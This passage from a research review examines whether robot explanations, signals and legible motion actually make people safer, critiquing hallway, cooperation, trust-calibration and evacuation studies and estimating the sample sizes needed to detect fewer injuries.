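| Last-moment shift to one side | 5 (12%) | 24 (33%) |
| Brushed against each other | 8 (19%) | 9 (12%) |
| Bumped into each other | 0 | 3 (4%) |

Misleading looks raised the share of encounters with a conflict from 30% to 49% (p = 0.045). But people brushed or bumped into each other in 19% of encounters when the researcher's look was accurate and 16% when it was misleading. The extra conflicts were all last-moment shifts, in which people corrected the mistake before they touched. All three full collisions followed a misleading look, but that would happen about 25% of the time even if the direction of the look made no difference.

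A robot may be less able than a person to correct such a mistake, because a heavy machine cannot sidestep in a fraction of a second. The field study is still a reason to be cautious about results that count only conflicts, because if people and protective stops already prevent most contacts, a signal could prevent many awkward encounters but few contacts.

### When the signal also makes room

Fernandez and colleagues' robot changed lanes at the same distance whether or not it signalled with its lights. If the lights reduced conflicts, they must have done so by changing how people moved. Results are harder to interpret when a robot signals through its movement, because moving aside early to show which side it will take also leaves people more room.

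This problem affects the experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026). Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, passing a robot that moved at up to 0.33 m/s. They passed it six times with each of five ways of steering. One only avoided collisions, and another emphasised which end of the hallway the robot was going to. The other three showed which side the robot would pass on, and two of these adapted the side to the person's movements.

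In an analysis that they added after the experiment, Goyal and colleagues measured how early each conflict was resolved. Let p be the robot's position relative to the person and v its relative velocity. If neither changes course, then

time until they are closest: τ = max(0, −(p · v) / |v|²)

predicted clearance = |p + τ·v|

A conflict counts as resolved once the predicted clearance between the person and the robot reaches 0.8 m and stays at least that large until they are closest. The researchers also estimated how much of the avoidance came from the robot's changes of velocity rather than the person's.

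| How the robot steered | Conflict resolved (seconds before closest point) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the side on which the two were starting to pass | 1.63 | 23% |
| Showed a side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% |
| Showed the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% |
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 | 14% |
| Showed which end it was going to | 0.08 | 9% |

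Showing the robot's destination didn't help because the destination was already obvious. A person in a hallway needs to know which side the robot will take, and emphasising the destination kept the robot on a straight line down the middle. Participants complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving".

Goyal and colleagues interpret earlier resolution of a conflict as a sign that people understood sooner which side the robot would take, but the measure can also improve when people haven't understood this. Suppose that, two seconds before they pass each other, a robot is half a metre to one side of a person's path and moving further to that side at 0.2 m/s. The predicted clearance is about 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 m. The conflict therefore counts as resolved at that point, even if the person is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed the robot.

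A second experiment makes this alternative more plausible. Another 45 people walked past the robot while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Conflicts were resolved earlier than in the first experiment with all three steering methods that the researchers tested again. If the measure mainly showed how quickly people read the robot's movement, we would expect distracted people to resolve conflicts later.

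| How the robot steered | Attentive people (seconds) | Distracted people (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the side on which the two were starting to pass | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| Showed the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11 m/s, which would lengthen these times by only about 12% if conflicts were resolved at the same distance. The robot also did more of the avoiding, especially when it was not trying to signal. In that condition, its share rose from 14% to 20%. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the two experiments used different people.

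The best evidence that the signal itself helped comes from the robot that picked a side at random. It ignored the person's preference and, in about half of the encounters, broke the local custom about which side to pass on. Conflicts were still resolved almost a second earlier than with the robot that only avoided collisions. But the random robot also moved aside sooner, so the extra room may explain some of the difference.

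People did at least three quarters of the avoiding in every version, so it matters whether they move the right way. In both experiments, they walked more smoothly beside the robot that reinforced the side on which the two were starting to pass each other than beside the one that only avoided collisions. This suggests that the reinforcing robot obstructed people less, but Goyal and colleagues did not report contacts or how closely people actually passed.

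### Keeping a distance from an unreadable arm

People may stay farther away from a robot because they can't tell what it is doing. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients that matched its colour. Each person worked with three kinds of robot movement. Legible movement exaggerated the direction of the cup, predictable movement was more direct, and functional movement avoided obstacles but could twist and turn.

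When the robot reached for one of two cups that stood close together, people identified the right cup in 33% less time with legible movement than with predictable movement. They took longest with functional movement. The gap between functional and predictable movement may be larger than usual, because the researchers generated several functional paths and chose the least legible.

People did not finish the whole order significantly faster with legible movement than with predictable movement. Some guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check. If the arm had been dangerous, looking back might have been worth the delay.

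Dragan and colleagues did not measure separation distance, but they noticed that some people leaned away from the functional arm and curved around it to reach the tray. If they had used distance to measure safety, the least readable movement might have seemed the safest. Distance can therefore be misleading unless researchers also record whether people kept away because they knew where the arm was going or because they did not.

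Most people were comfortable even with the functional arm and worked while it was moving. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted it too much because they were in a laboratory. People rated legible and predictable movement about equally safe and comfortable, though they identified the cup faster when the movement was legible.

Questionnaires in the hallway experiments also missed differences in behaviour. Neither Fernandez and colleagues nor Hart and colleagues found a significant difference between their groups on any question. Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between the five ways of steering. That question may have been a poor test, since people in a hallway could tell where the robot was going without knowing which side it would take. The groups in the Texas experiments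 were also small, so their questionnaires could have detected only large differences.

### Do people who understand a robot cause fewer safety stops?

Many industrial robots stop when somebody enters their workspace, so a worker who knows what the robot will do next could time their movements to avoid triggering a stop. Narayan presents this as an established effect, citing a 2022 review by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*. But Booth and colleagues discuss these stops in an example they describe as hypothetical, where they argue that an assembly worker who has seen a robot's range of movements could keep it running by staying out of its way. They give no count of stops, so the claim is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

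In an article from MIT AeroAstro, Booth also warns that a wrong idea of how a robot behaves can put people "in serious danger". This too is an argument about what could happen rather than a measured result.

The assembly example also shows how understanding could increase a risk. Booth and colleagues point out that workers who learn only the outer limits of a robot's reach will be too cautious, because the robot seldom goes that far. They would prefer workers to learn where it usually moves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an arm can reach 1.3 m but stays within 0.9 m in 99% of its movements. A worker who has learned the usual range may stand 1.1 m away. If the arm makes 2,000 movements a day, about 20 go beyond 0.9 m, and some of these could reach the worker. The worker would also need to know when the long reaches happen.

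Fernandez and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the claim about stops, because their robot halted whenever a person was within 1 m. Conflicts, which included both stops and last-moment swerves, fell from nine in ten to two in ten when people had seen the lights in use. The robot probably stopped less often too, but the researchers did not report stops separately.

A factory could test the claim fairly easily if its safety controller logs every protective stop. In the earlier example with 80 conflicts a year, training that halved the conflicts would cut logged stops from about 80 to 40, but the fall in contacts would be far too small to detect. The factory would also need to record how often workers passed the robot, since they could reduce stops just by avoiding it.

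The log would still omit any encounter the sensors don't detect, such as one behind a stack of pallets, so the number of stops might fall sharply while the most dangerous encounters continued.

### Safety that does not depend on understanding

Some researchers rely on the robot to keep people safe, whether or not those people can read its intentions. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) attributes improvements in physical safety to robots that track people, predict their next movements and adjust their own paths. It treats understandable movement as a further aim that helps people and robots coordinate comfortably.

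*Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction* (2020) tested whether a robot could work safely and efficiently beside someone who ignored it completely. The researchers told participants not to respond to the robot as long as its emergency brakes kept the situation under control. If people stayed safe in such a test, their safety would come from the robot's predictions and brakes rather than from their understanding of the robot.

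Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied how teamwork, satisfaction, and people's sense of safety and comfort changed when a robot working close to them planned its movements around them. Such a robot can leave more space between itself and a person without explaining anything. A study of explanations therefore needs to keep the robot's path the same with and without an explanation, or the planner's effect may be mistaken for the explanation's.

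It is also hard to test people's understanding while a real robot is moving. *Legible Shared Autonomy* paused its simulated trials to ask people which goal the robot had inferred. It also had 15 people steer a real arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, but did not interrupt these trials, because stopping the arm partway would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks. It instead measured how intuitive people found the arm, how well they felt they had worked with it, how much effort they put into steering and how efficiently they did the task. None of these measures shows whether people stayed out of harm's way.

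### Would telling people the rule work better?

In Fernandez and colleagues' hallway study, explaining the robot's policy to people might have worked better than the lights. The robot always moved to its left, so anyone who knew this could have chosen the other side from the start. The researchers did not test this, because they wanted a signal that worked without instruction.

Such a simple rule would be less reliable for a robot with exceptions. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the robot goes left 950 times and right 50 times, for example when a door on the left is open. Suppose also that people notice and understand its lights 80% of the time, and that somebody with the wrong expectation, or none, always has a conflict. (These numbers are invented too.)

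| What people have to go on | Conflicts in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| The rule that the robot goes left | 50 |
| The lights | 200 |
| The rule and the lights | 10 |
| The rule and the lights, but people who know the rule notice the lights only 40% of the time | 30 |

The rule prevents more conflicts than the lights because it also works when people miss the signal. But all the conflicts that remain under the rule happen in the exceptional cases, when people are confident but wrong. The lights can correct this mistake if people are still looking at them. The last row shows what happens if knowing the rule makes people stop looking.

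A proper comparison would give one group the rule, one the lights, one both and one neither, with the robot following the same paths for all four. It would also have to include the exceptions and count conflicts in those cases separately. Distinguishing a 5% conflict rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence would take roughly 280 encounters in each group, compared with ten in the Texas experiment.

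## Do explanations lead people to trust a robot when they should not?

Explanations can lead people to trust a robot when they shouldn't, because people may accept a reason without checking it. But some explanations have helped people reject bad advice by revealing a robot's uncertainty or its conflicting sensor readings. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to record in which cases people trust the robot, as well as how much they trust it.

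*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as a belief that another party will act to reduce a risk that the trusting person has taken. For example, a worker trusts a robot if they walk into an aisle because the robot said it was clear. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's actual reliability.

### More trust and better-placed trust

When a robot gives advice, there are four possible outcomes.

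| | Person follows the robot | Person overrides the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right | Correct decision | Disuse: the person gives up useful help |
| Robot is wrong | Over-reliance: the person may get hurt | Correct decision |

People who become better at judging when to trust the robot follow it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, whereas people who simply trust it more also follow it more often when it is wrong.

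Suppose a robot tells a worker 1,000 times a year that an aisle is clear. It is right 900 times, but the other 100 times a forklift is coming. The table compares three versions of this robot, using invented numbers.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that admits when the view is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 900) | 720 | 855 | 765 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 100) | 40 | 80 | 10 |
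| Compliance (share of all advice followed) | 76% | 93.5% | 77.5% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 87.5% | 85.5% |

The persuasive explanation produces the highest compliance and, because the robot is usually right, the most correct decisions. But the worker steps in front of a forklift 80 times instead of 40. The explanation that mentions a blocked view hardly changes compliance but reduces the dangerous cases to 10.

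*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) advises researchers to measure trust with both a questionnaire and a behaviour such as compliance. This is better than using a questionnaire alone, but in the aisle example even measuring compliance would lead researchers to choose the wrong robot. They also need to report separately how often people followed wrong advice.

Some experiments aim to restore trust after a robot lets somebody down. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), the robot explains itself while it is still acting against the person's wishes, because an explanation then may work better than a later one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a simulated hospital robot that delivers medicines and succeeds 75% of the time. After a failure, it gives a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. People then choose whether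 to let the robot make the next delivery or steer it themselves. The message does not change the robot's success rate, so persuading more people to rely on it helps only if they would do worse by steering.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) varied both a robot's reliability and its explanations. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), added a fourth kind of message. In an online game, people played three missions, searching eight buildings in a foreign town in each. A robot scanned each building first and told the player whether it was safe.

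The player then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A player who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again.

The robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP for situations the robot can't observe completely. It had a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, and it combined their readings into a probability of danger. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Wang and colleagues put its error rate at 16.7%.

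Each player worked with one version of the robot, which gave one of four kinds of message:

- only its verdict, for example that the café was safe
- the verdict with the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera
- the verdict with the readings of all three sensors
- the verdict with a level of confidence, such as 78%

The table shows the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

| Explanation | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Compliance | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
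|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |

People made significantly more correct decisions and completed far more missions when the robot reported three sensor readings or its level of confidence. The two-sensor message was no better than none. It could show players that the camera was unreliable, but they still couldn't tell whether gunmen were inside. When the robot also reported what its microphone had picked up, players could notice an unfriendly conversation and put on the gear. The confidence message worked in a similar way, because the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed.

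### Did people follow less bad advice?

Compliance rose with the helpful explanations, though not significantly, so it might look as if people were relying more on a faulty robot. The published averages make it possible to check. Let C be compliance, K the share of correct decisions and e the robot's error rate. If F is the share of all decisions in which people followed wrong advice, then

C = (right advice followed) + F

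K = (right advice followed) + (e − F)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

F = (C − K + e) / 2

Without an explanation, F, the share of all decisions in which people followed wrong advice, is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2, or 9.5%. The robot was wrong in 16.7% of cases, so people followed about 57% of its wrong advice. The same calculation gives 59% with the two-sensor message, 34% with the three-sensor message and 28% with the confidence message. The share of right advice that people overrode fell from about 22% with no explanation to 4% with the confidence message. So with the confidence message, people followed more advice overall but about half as much wrong advice. These are rough estimates, because players who died searched some buildings again, which may have changed how often they met the robot's errors.

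Even with the best explanation, people followed more than a quarter of the robot's wrong advice. They may have trusted the robot when its confidence was too low. Suppose a player who dies loses 20 minutes to repeated searching, while wearing the gear takes one minute. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 1/20, or 5%, so a player should go in without it only if the robot is more than 95% confident that the building is safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that a player might learn to distrust the robot when its confidence is below, for example, 75%. At 80% confidence, that player would go in unprotected with a 20% chance of being killed.

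The score for correct decisions also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a player who wears the gear in a safe building only loses a minute, while one who leaves it off in a dangerous building dies. This may explain an odd result with the robot that was always right. People who heard its level of confidence followed its advice less often than those who heard only the verdict (87.8% against 93.4%), yet completed more missions (94.7% against 77.4%). Perhaps they wore the gear in buildings that the robot had correctly called safe. Neither difference was statistically significant.

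### How far to believe the result

The two papers use the same groups for three of the four messages, so they amount to one experiment. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence messages only after the two-sensor message had failed to help, so the groups differed in when they took part as well as in what they heard.

A more worrying problem is that everyone who skipped questions or left the game was in a group that received explanations. The researchers could analyse only 37 of the 50 people assigned to the faulty robot with a helpful explanation. But even if the other 13 had failed every mission, the group's average success rate would have been about 71%, well above the 52% without explanations.

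The questionnaire answers are harder to trust than the game results. People who heard only the robot's verdict rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.82 out of 7 if the robot was always right and at 3.66 if it was faulty. Both groups had received equally little information, so people seem to have mistaken a robot that worked well for one they understood. Those who heard the faulty robot's confidence rated their understanding at 5.51, although they would not have learned from a percentage how the robot reached its decisions or that its camera needed repair.

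When the robot reported its level of confidence, people also trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 against 6.18). This is reasonable if they meant the robot was useful to work with, but it would be dangerous if they carried that trust over to a robot that didn't report its confidence.

### People who followed a robot that had just failed

People may rely too much on a robot even when it explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. According to Georgia Tech's account of the work, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot had led some people into the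 wrong room and driven in circles before it found the right one.

The main experiment is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first appears. The robot directed people to an exit at the back of the building, and the smoke was in the hallway they had entered through. Someone could sensibly have moved away from the smoke without trusting the robot at all.

A follow-up experiment with six people is more troubling, because the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that, across all versions of the experiment, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it were all among the 16 people in the follow-ups,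 since everyone in the main experiment followed it.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other reasons the researchers considered. People may have followed the robot because they knew they were not in real danger, because they were being polite, or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Wagner and colleagues also point out that when a person sees no alternative, observers can mistake that person's decision for trust.

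People will follow a robot to an exit even when smoke gives them no reason to choose it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which smoke alarms went off while people were reading in an office. Twelve of 14 followed a robot towards an unfamiliar exit that was farther away. This robot had not made any mistakes, so following it was less surprising, but the longer route could have mattered in a real fire.

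In Robinette and colleagues' experiments, some people did not follow the robot, but only when it made an error during the emergency itself. Wang and colleagues' players likewise did best when they received information about the building in front of them. Both results suggest that a robot should warn people of its limits at the moment they have to decide, since they may not apply what they learned earlier.

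### Reasons that give no information

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no useful information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found in 1978 that people were more likely to agree to a request that came with one.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested this with a simulated robot in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. The robot led online participants to a meeting room, taking them in a figure of eight around some desks on the way. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated people ran one way, and the robot pointed the other way and displayed one of four messages. The baseline comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

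| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
| The request, because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

According to the abstract, even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot. The evidence for this is weak. Adding "because I am a robot" to the request raised the share of people who followed the robot from 22% to 25%, a difference of about two people in a group of 60. The researchers acknowledge that the increase with this uninformative reason was not statistically significant even when compared with no message. They expect such reasons to be more persuasive under the stress of a real evacuation, but have not tested this.

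The most persuasive message was the robot's claim to know the closest exit. Nearly four times as many people followed a robot that made this claim as followed one with no message, a significant difference. But the crowd's exit was exactly as far away, so the claim gave people no reason to prefer the robot's exit. They had also just watched this robot get lost on the way to a meeting room. A false reason that sounds relevant may therefore be more dangerous than an obviously empty one.

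The experiment could not show whether the explanations made people safer or less safe, because both exits were equally good. To find out, researchers would need to make the robot's exit better in some runs and worse in others.

In a second experiment with 116 people, a message of several sentences persuaded no more people than a single sentence did, and those who saw the longer message took about 7.5 seconds more to get out.

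Online results may also understate how readily people follow a faulty robot. Without a message, 12% of people followed it in this simulation, while everyone did in the main experiment that Robinette and colleagues ran in a building. The simulation included a crowd going the other way, which could explain some of the difference, but Georgia Tech also reports that people in earlier simulations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

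### When does stating uncertainty help?

Researchers who favour explanations can reply that the robot should report its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' results support this, because people followed only about half as much bad advice when the robot reported its confidence. The robot's software could also produce a more direct warning, such as that its image processing fails to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time. The experiments didn't include that message, so it is unclear whether people would have used it well.

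A robot's stated confidence helps people spot its mistakes only if it is lower when the robot is wrong. Suppose two robots are each right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The first reports 97% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so a person who ignores any advice below 75% avoids all 100 mistakes. The second reports 90% every time. That matches how often it is right, but the same person follows all 100 pieces of wrong advice. Wang and colleagues' robot resembled the first one because it had other sensors that could contradict the camera. A robot with only a camera might have reported high confidence even when it was wrong.

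A robot's estimate of its own chance of success can also be wrong. Cruz and colleagues warn that a robot may give a wrong explanation early in its training, before it has enough experience to answer properly. If the explanation seems coherent, people may trust it without justification and, in critical cases, put themselves in danger. The researchers did not test this with people, but their simulation shows how large such an error could be. At one point, moving left would usually take the robot into an area it had to avoid. Counting past runs gave this move a 4.8% chance of success, but calculating it from Q-values gave 22.7%. The robot still chose the better move, but if it had been advising someone, it would have told them that a very bad move was almost five times as likely to succeed as it was.

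Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) therefore argue in *Explaining in Time* that robots working among people need to give high-fidelity explanations. They consider reasons constructed after the fact "highly problematic", because people base their next actions on what they think the robot is doing. Fidelity would prevent a robot from inventing a reason, but it would not help if the robot accurately reported a decision based on a broken camera.

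People may also notice a possible mistake and follow the robot anyway. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot and most often assumed the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to do what the robot recommended. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. So even if an explanation helps people recognise an error, they may still follow the robot.

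*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't judge its content. It recommends that systems make users stop and check, for example by asking them why the advice might be wrong, but a worker in the path of a moving robot arm would have no time to do this.

Another proposal is to give people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, in the hope of reducing disuse without an equal increase in over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with this approach, using an AI assistant instead of a robot. But a person's trust may be low because the robot is wrong. If a worker rightly doubts a robot's claim that an aisle is clear, a supporting explanation could talk the worker out of that doubt and lead to a collision with an oncoming forklift.

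### Explanations written by language models

Hayes and Shah's system filled in fixed sentence templates, but large language models make it easy for a robot to give a fluent reason for almost anything. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that derives a decision path from recorded states and actions, then has a language model explain it in free-form text. Laypeople found these explanations as helpful for predicting the next action as those written by a human expert. The explanations also contained significantly fewer hallucinations, or invented details, than when the behaviour was described to the model in other ways.

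Reducing hallucinations may not be enough if people can't tell which explanations still contain them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of brain imaging in which GPT-4, a language model, wrote reasons for its recommendations. People treated detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to the model even when it was wrong. It is uncertain whether people would react the same way to a robot they can see moving, since its behaviour might contradict its explanations.

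One way to limit how much a language model makes up is to give it facts from a structured record. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines a language model with an ontology, a formal description of the things a robot knows about and how they are related. In an industrial setting, the combination produced clearer and more concise explanations than the ontology alone.

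As with model reconciliation, though, a shorter explanation can leave out information that matters for safety. If a robot's camera showed an empty room while its microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, a language model might report only that the room was probably safe, and nobody would learn that the sensor readings conflicted.

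## Why is it hard to show that explanations prevent injuries?

Injuries near robots are rare, so an experiment would need thousands of trials to show that an explanation prevents them. Researchers measure ratings, predictions or near misses instead, and any of these can improve while the number of injuries stays the same.

### How many trials would a direct test need?

Suppose that people touch a moving robot in 1% of trials without an explanation, and that an explanation halves this to 0.5%. Researchers usually want a 5% significance level, which means that a useless explanation would appear to have an effect in only 5% of experiments. They also want 80% power, which means that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. The number of trials n in each of two equal groups is then approximately

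n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two contact rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to the 80% power. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 = 4,671

or about 4,700 trials per group. The group without an explanation would have about 47 contacts, and the other group about 23. For any rare event, an experiment needs roughly those 47 events in the first group to detect a halving, so the rarer the event, the longer the experiment. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of an arm that people pass 10,000 times a year, with 0.08 contacts a year.

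| Event | Rate without explanation | Rate with explanation | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path conflict in a narrow hallway | 50% | 25% | 55 |
| Near miss | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Contact, no protective stop | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Contact, working protective stop | 8 in a million | 4 in a million | 5.9 million |

One arm making 10,000 passes a year would take about 590 years to make 5.9 million. A company with 500 arms in each group could make that many per group in about 14 months.

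Laboratory experiments are far too small to show that explanations prevent injuries. Haney and Liang's *A literature review on safety perception and trust during human-robot interaction* examined 50 experiments with autonomous mobile robots, which had an average sample of 48 people. If researchers split 48 people into two groups of 24 and gave each person one trial, there would be about a 70% chance that nobody touched the robot. Even for frequent events, groups of this size could detect only a very large change, such as a fall in conflicts from 50% to about 15%.

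Researchers could ask each person to do more trials. If 24 people did 196 trials each, a group would reach the required 4,700. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent, and a careless person is likely to be careless in many of them. Researchers correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 to 1. Even with ρ at only 0.02, the divisor is 4.9, so the 4,700 trials give about as much information as 960 independent ones. The experiment would need about 120 people in each group.

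### Outcomes that stand in for injury

The table lists the surrogate outcomes in rough order, starting with those furthest from harm. The last column shows what researchers would have to establish before inferring each outcome from the one above it.

| Outcome | Example | What would justify the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | Number of nodes in a decision tree | |
| Rating | How clear people say the explanation is | People find policies with better scores clearer |
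| Prediction accuracy | Correct answers about the robot's next move | Explanations that improve ratings also improve predictions, including in dangerous situations |
| Behaviour | When and where people step aside | People still predict correctly while working, and act on it in time |
| Near miss | Conflicts per 1,000 passes | People change their behaviour when the robot is actually in their way |
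| Contact | Touches, and how hard they are | The share of near misses that end in contact is the same with and without the explanation |

Even a contact may not injure anyone, so the final inference depends on the force and the part of the body.

Researchers often measure only what is near the top of this table. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only people's opinions. They want experiments to measure what people do with an explanation, for example whether they can debug a program or work with it. Gebellí, Lemaignan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of mental models*, similarly distinguish how accurately people understand a robot from how well they say they understand it. The user study by Shefin and colleagues tested people's predictions, which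 are only in the third row.

Even if workers who predict a robot better have fewer near misses, that doesn't show that better prediction prevents near misses. Experienced workers may predict the robot better and also have fewer near misses because they know the building. An explanation that taught new workers to predict the robot just as well might then prevent few near misses. Better evidence would come from several experiments in which explanations improved predictions by different amounts, and near misses fell most where predictions improved most.

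The effect can also shrink from one row to the next. Suppose an explanation halves the share of unusual moves that people predict wrongly, from 40% to 20%. If people are looking at the robot during only half of these moves, and have a conflict whenever they aren't looking or predict wrongly, conflicts fall from 70% of unusual moves to 60%, a relative reduction of only 14%.

Some experimental measures can improve when people are in more danger. Haney and Liang describe an experiment by Fischer and colleagues that counted how often people glanced away from the robot, on the theory that people who feel safe don't monitor it. But a person who looks away is less likely to see the robot turn towards them. In an experiment by Alves and colleagues, "hesitation" included visually checking the robot and letting it go first. Both may be sensible ways to avoid a collision, so a signal that reduced hesitation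 would not necessarily make people safer.

### How often do researchers test people, real robots or safety?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers explainable AI in general. Of 18,254 papers, only 128 (0.7%) included any evaluation with people. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers checked only the 253 papers that matched search terms such as "user experiments" and could have missed papers that described their participants in other words.

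Gyevnar and Towers make a similar complaint about explainable reinforcement learning, where they say researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting people.

*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) reviewed 22 papers that proposed ways for robots to generate explanations. Eighteen of the papers used only simulation, three used only physical robots and one used both. Half of the 22 proposed a way to evaluate the explanations, but only one of those 11 used a physical robot. Its method replayed the robot's past behaviour to help people understand what had happened.

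Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues list several measures as common, including how satisfied people were, how many words the explanation contained and how accurate it was, but they don't list contacts or near misses. The full literature may be weaker still, because they dropped seven papers with low quality scores from their review, and they gave papers points for running an experiment and for evaluating their explanations.

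Haney and Liang looked for research that could make workers safer around mobile robots, so their review is more relevant to injury. It covers robot speed and appearance as well as signals of intent, so most of the experiments did not test explanations.

| Feature of the experiment | Number (out of 50) |
|---|---|
| Used a questionnaire | 38 |
| Measured behaviour | 35 |
| Asked people how safe they felt or how safe the robot was | 10 |
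| Counted conflicts or hesitations | 5 |
| Used an industrial mobile robot | 2 |
| Took place in the field with experienced workers | 1 |

None of the behavioural measures that Haney and Liang describe counted contacts or injuries. Five experiments counted conflicts or hesitations, including the two in the Texas hallways that used turn signals and a turning head. The most common measure was the distance between person and robot, and its results were inconsistent. Brandl and colleagues found that people wanted a fast robot to stop farther away than a slow one (about 1.02 m against 0.84 m), while Rossi and colleagues found that people accepted smaller distances at higher speeds.

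Recent work still has similar limits. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a virtual reality experiment that compared two ways for people to give a robot feedback. It analysed data from 44 people, in groups of 23 and 21, recruited at the researchers' own institute. The experiment measured perceived safety, mental workload and sense of control. These measures can indicate whether people felt comfortable, but the experiment could not test whether either method prevents injuries, because a virtual robot cannot hit anyone.

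### Other causes of a difference

Even a large experiment can give the wrong answer if the groups differ in more than the explanation. Suppose a company replaces a robot's neural network with a readable decision tree and contacts fall. The tree may have made the robot brake earlier because it uses one cautious distance for every situation. Then contacts would have fallen even if nobody had read the tree. To test whether reading the tree helps, the company has to run the same tree for both groups and show it to only one.

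Attention can have a similar effect. If people stand still for three seconds to read a message while the robot drives past, they will have fewer conflicts whether or not they understand the message. They can also have more conflicts if they keep walking and look at a screen instead of the robot. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of explanations by robots and virtual characters, finds some evidence that explanations make failed interactions less likely. But it finds mixed results for efficiency, and suggests that the time people need to understand an explanation may cancel out the time it saves. Sakai and Nagai note that in a disaster there may be no time to explain anything.

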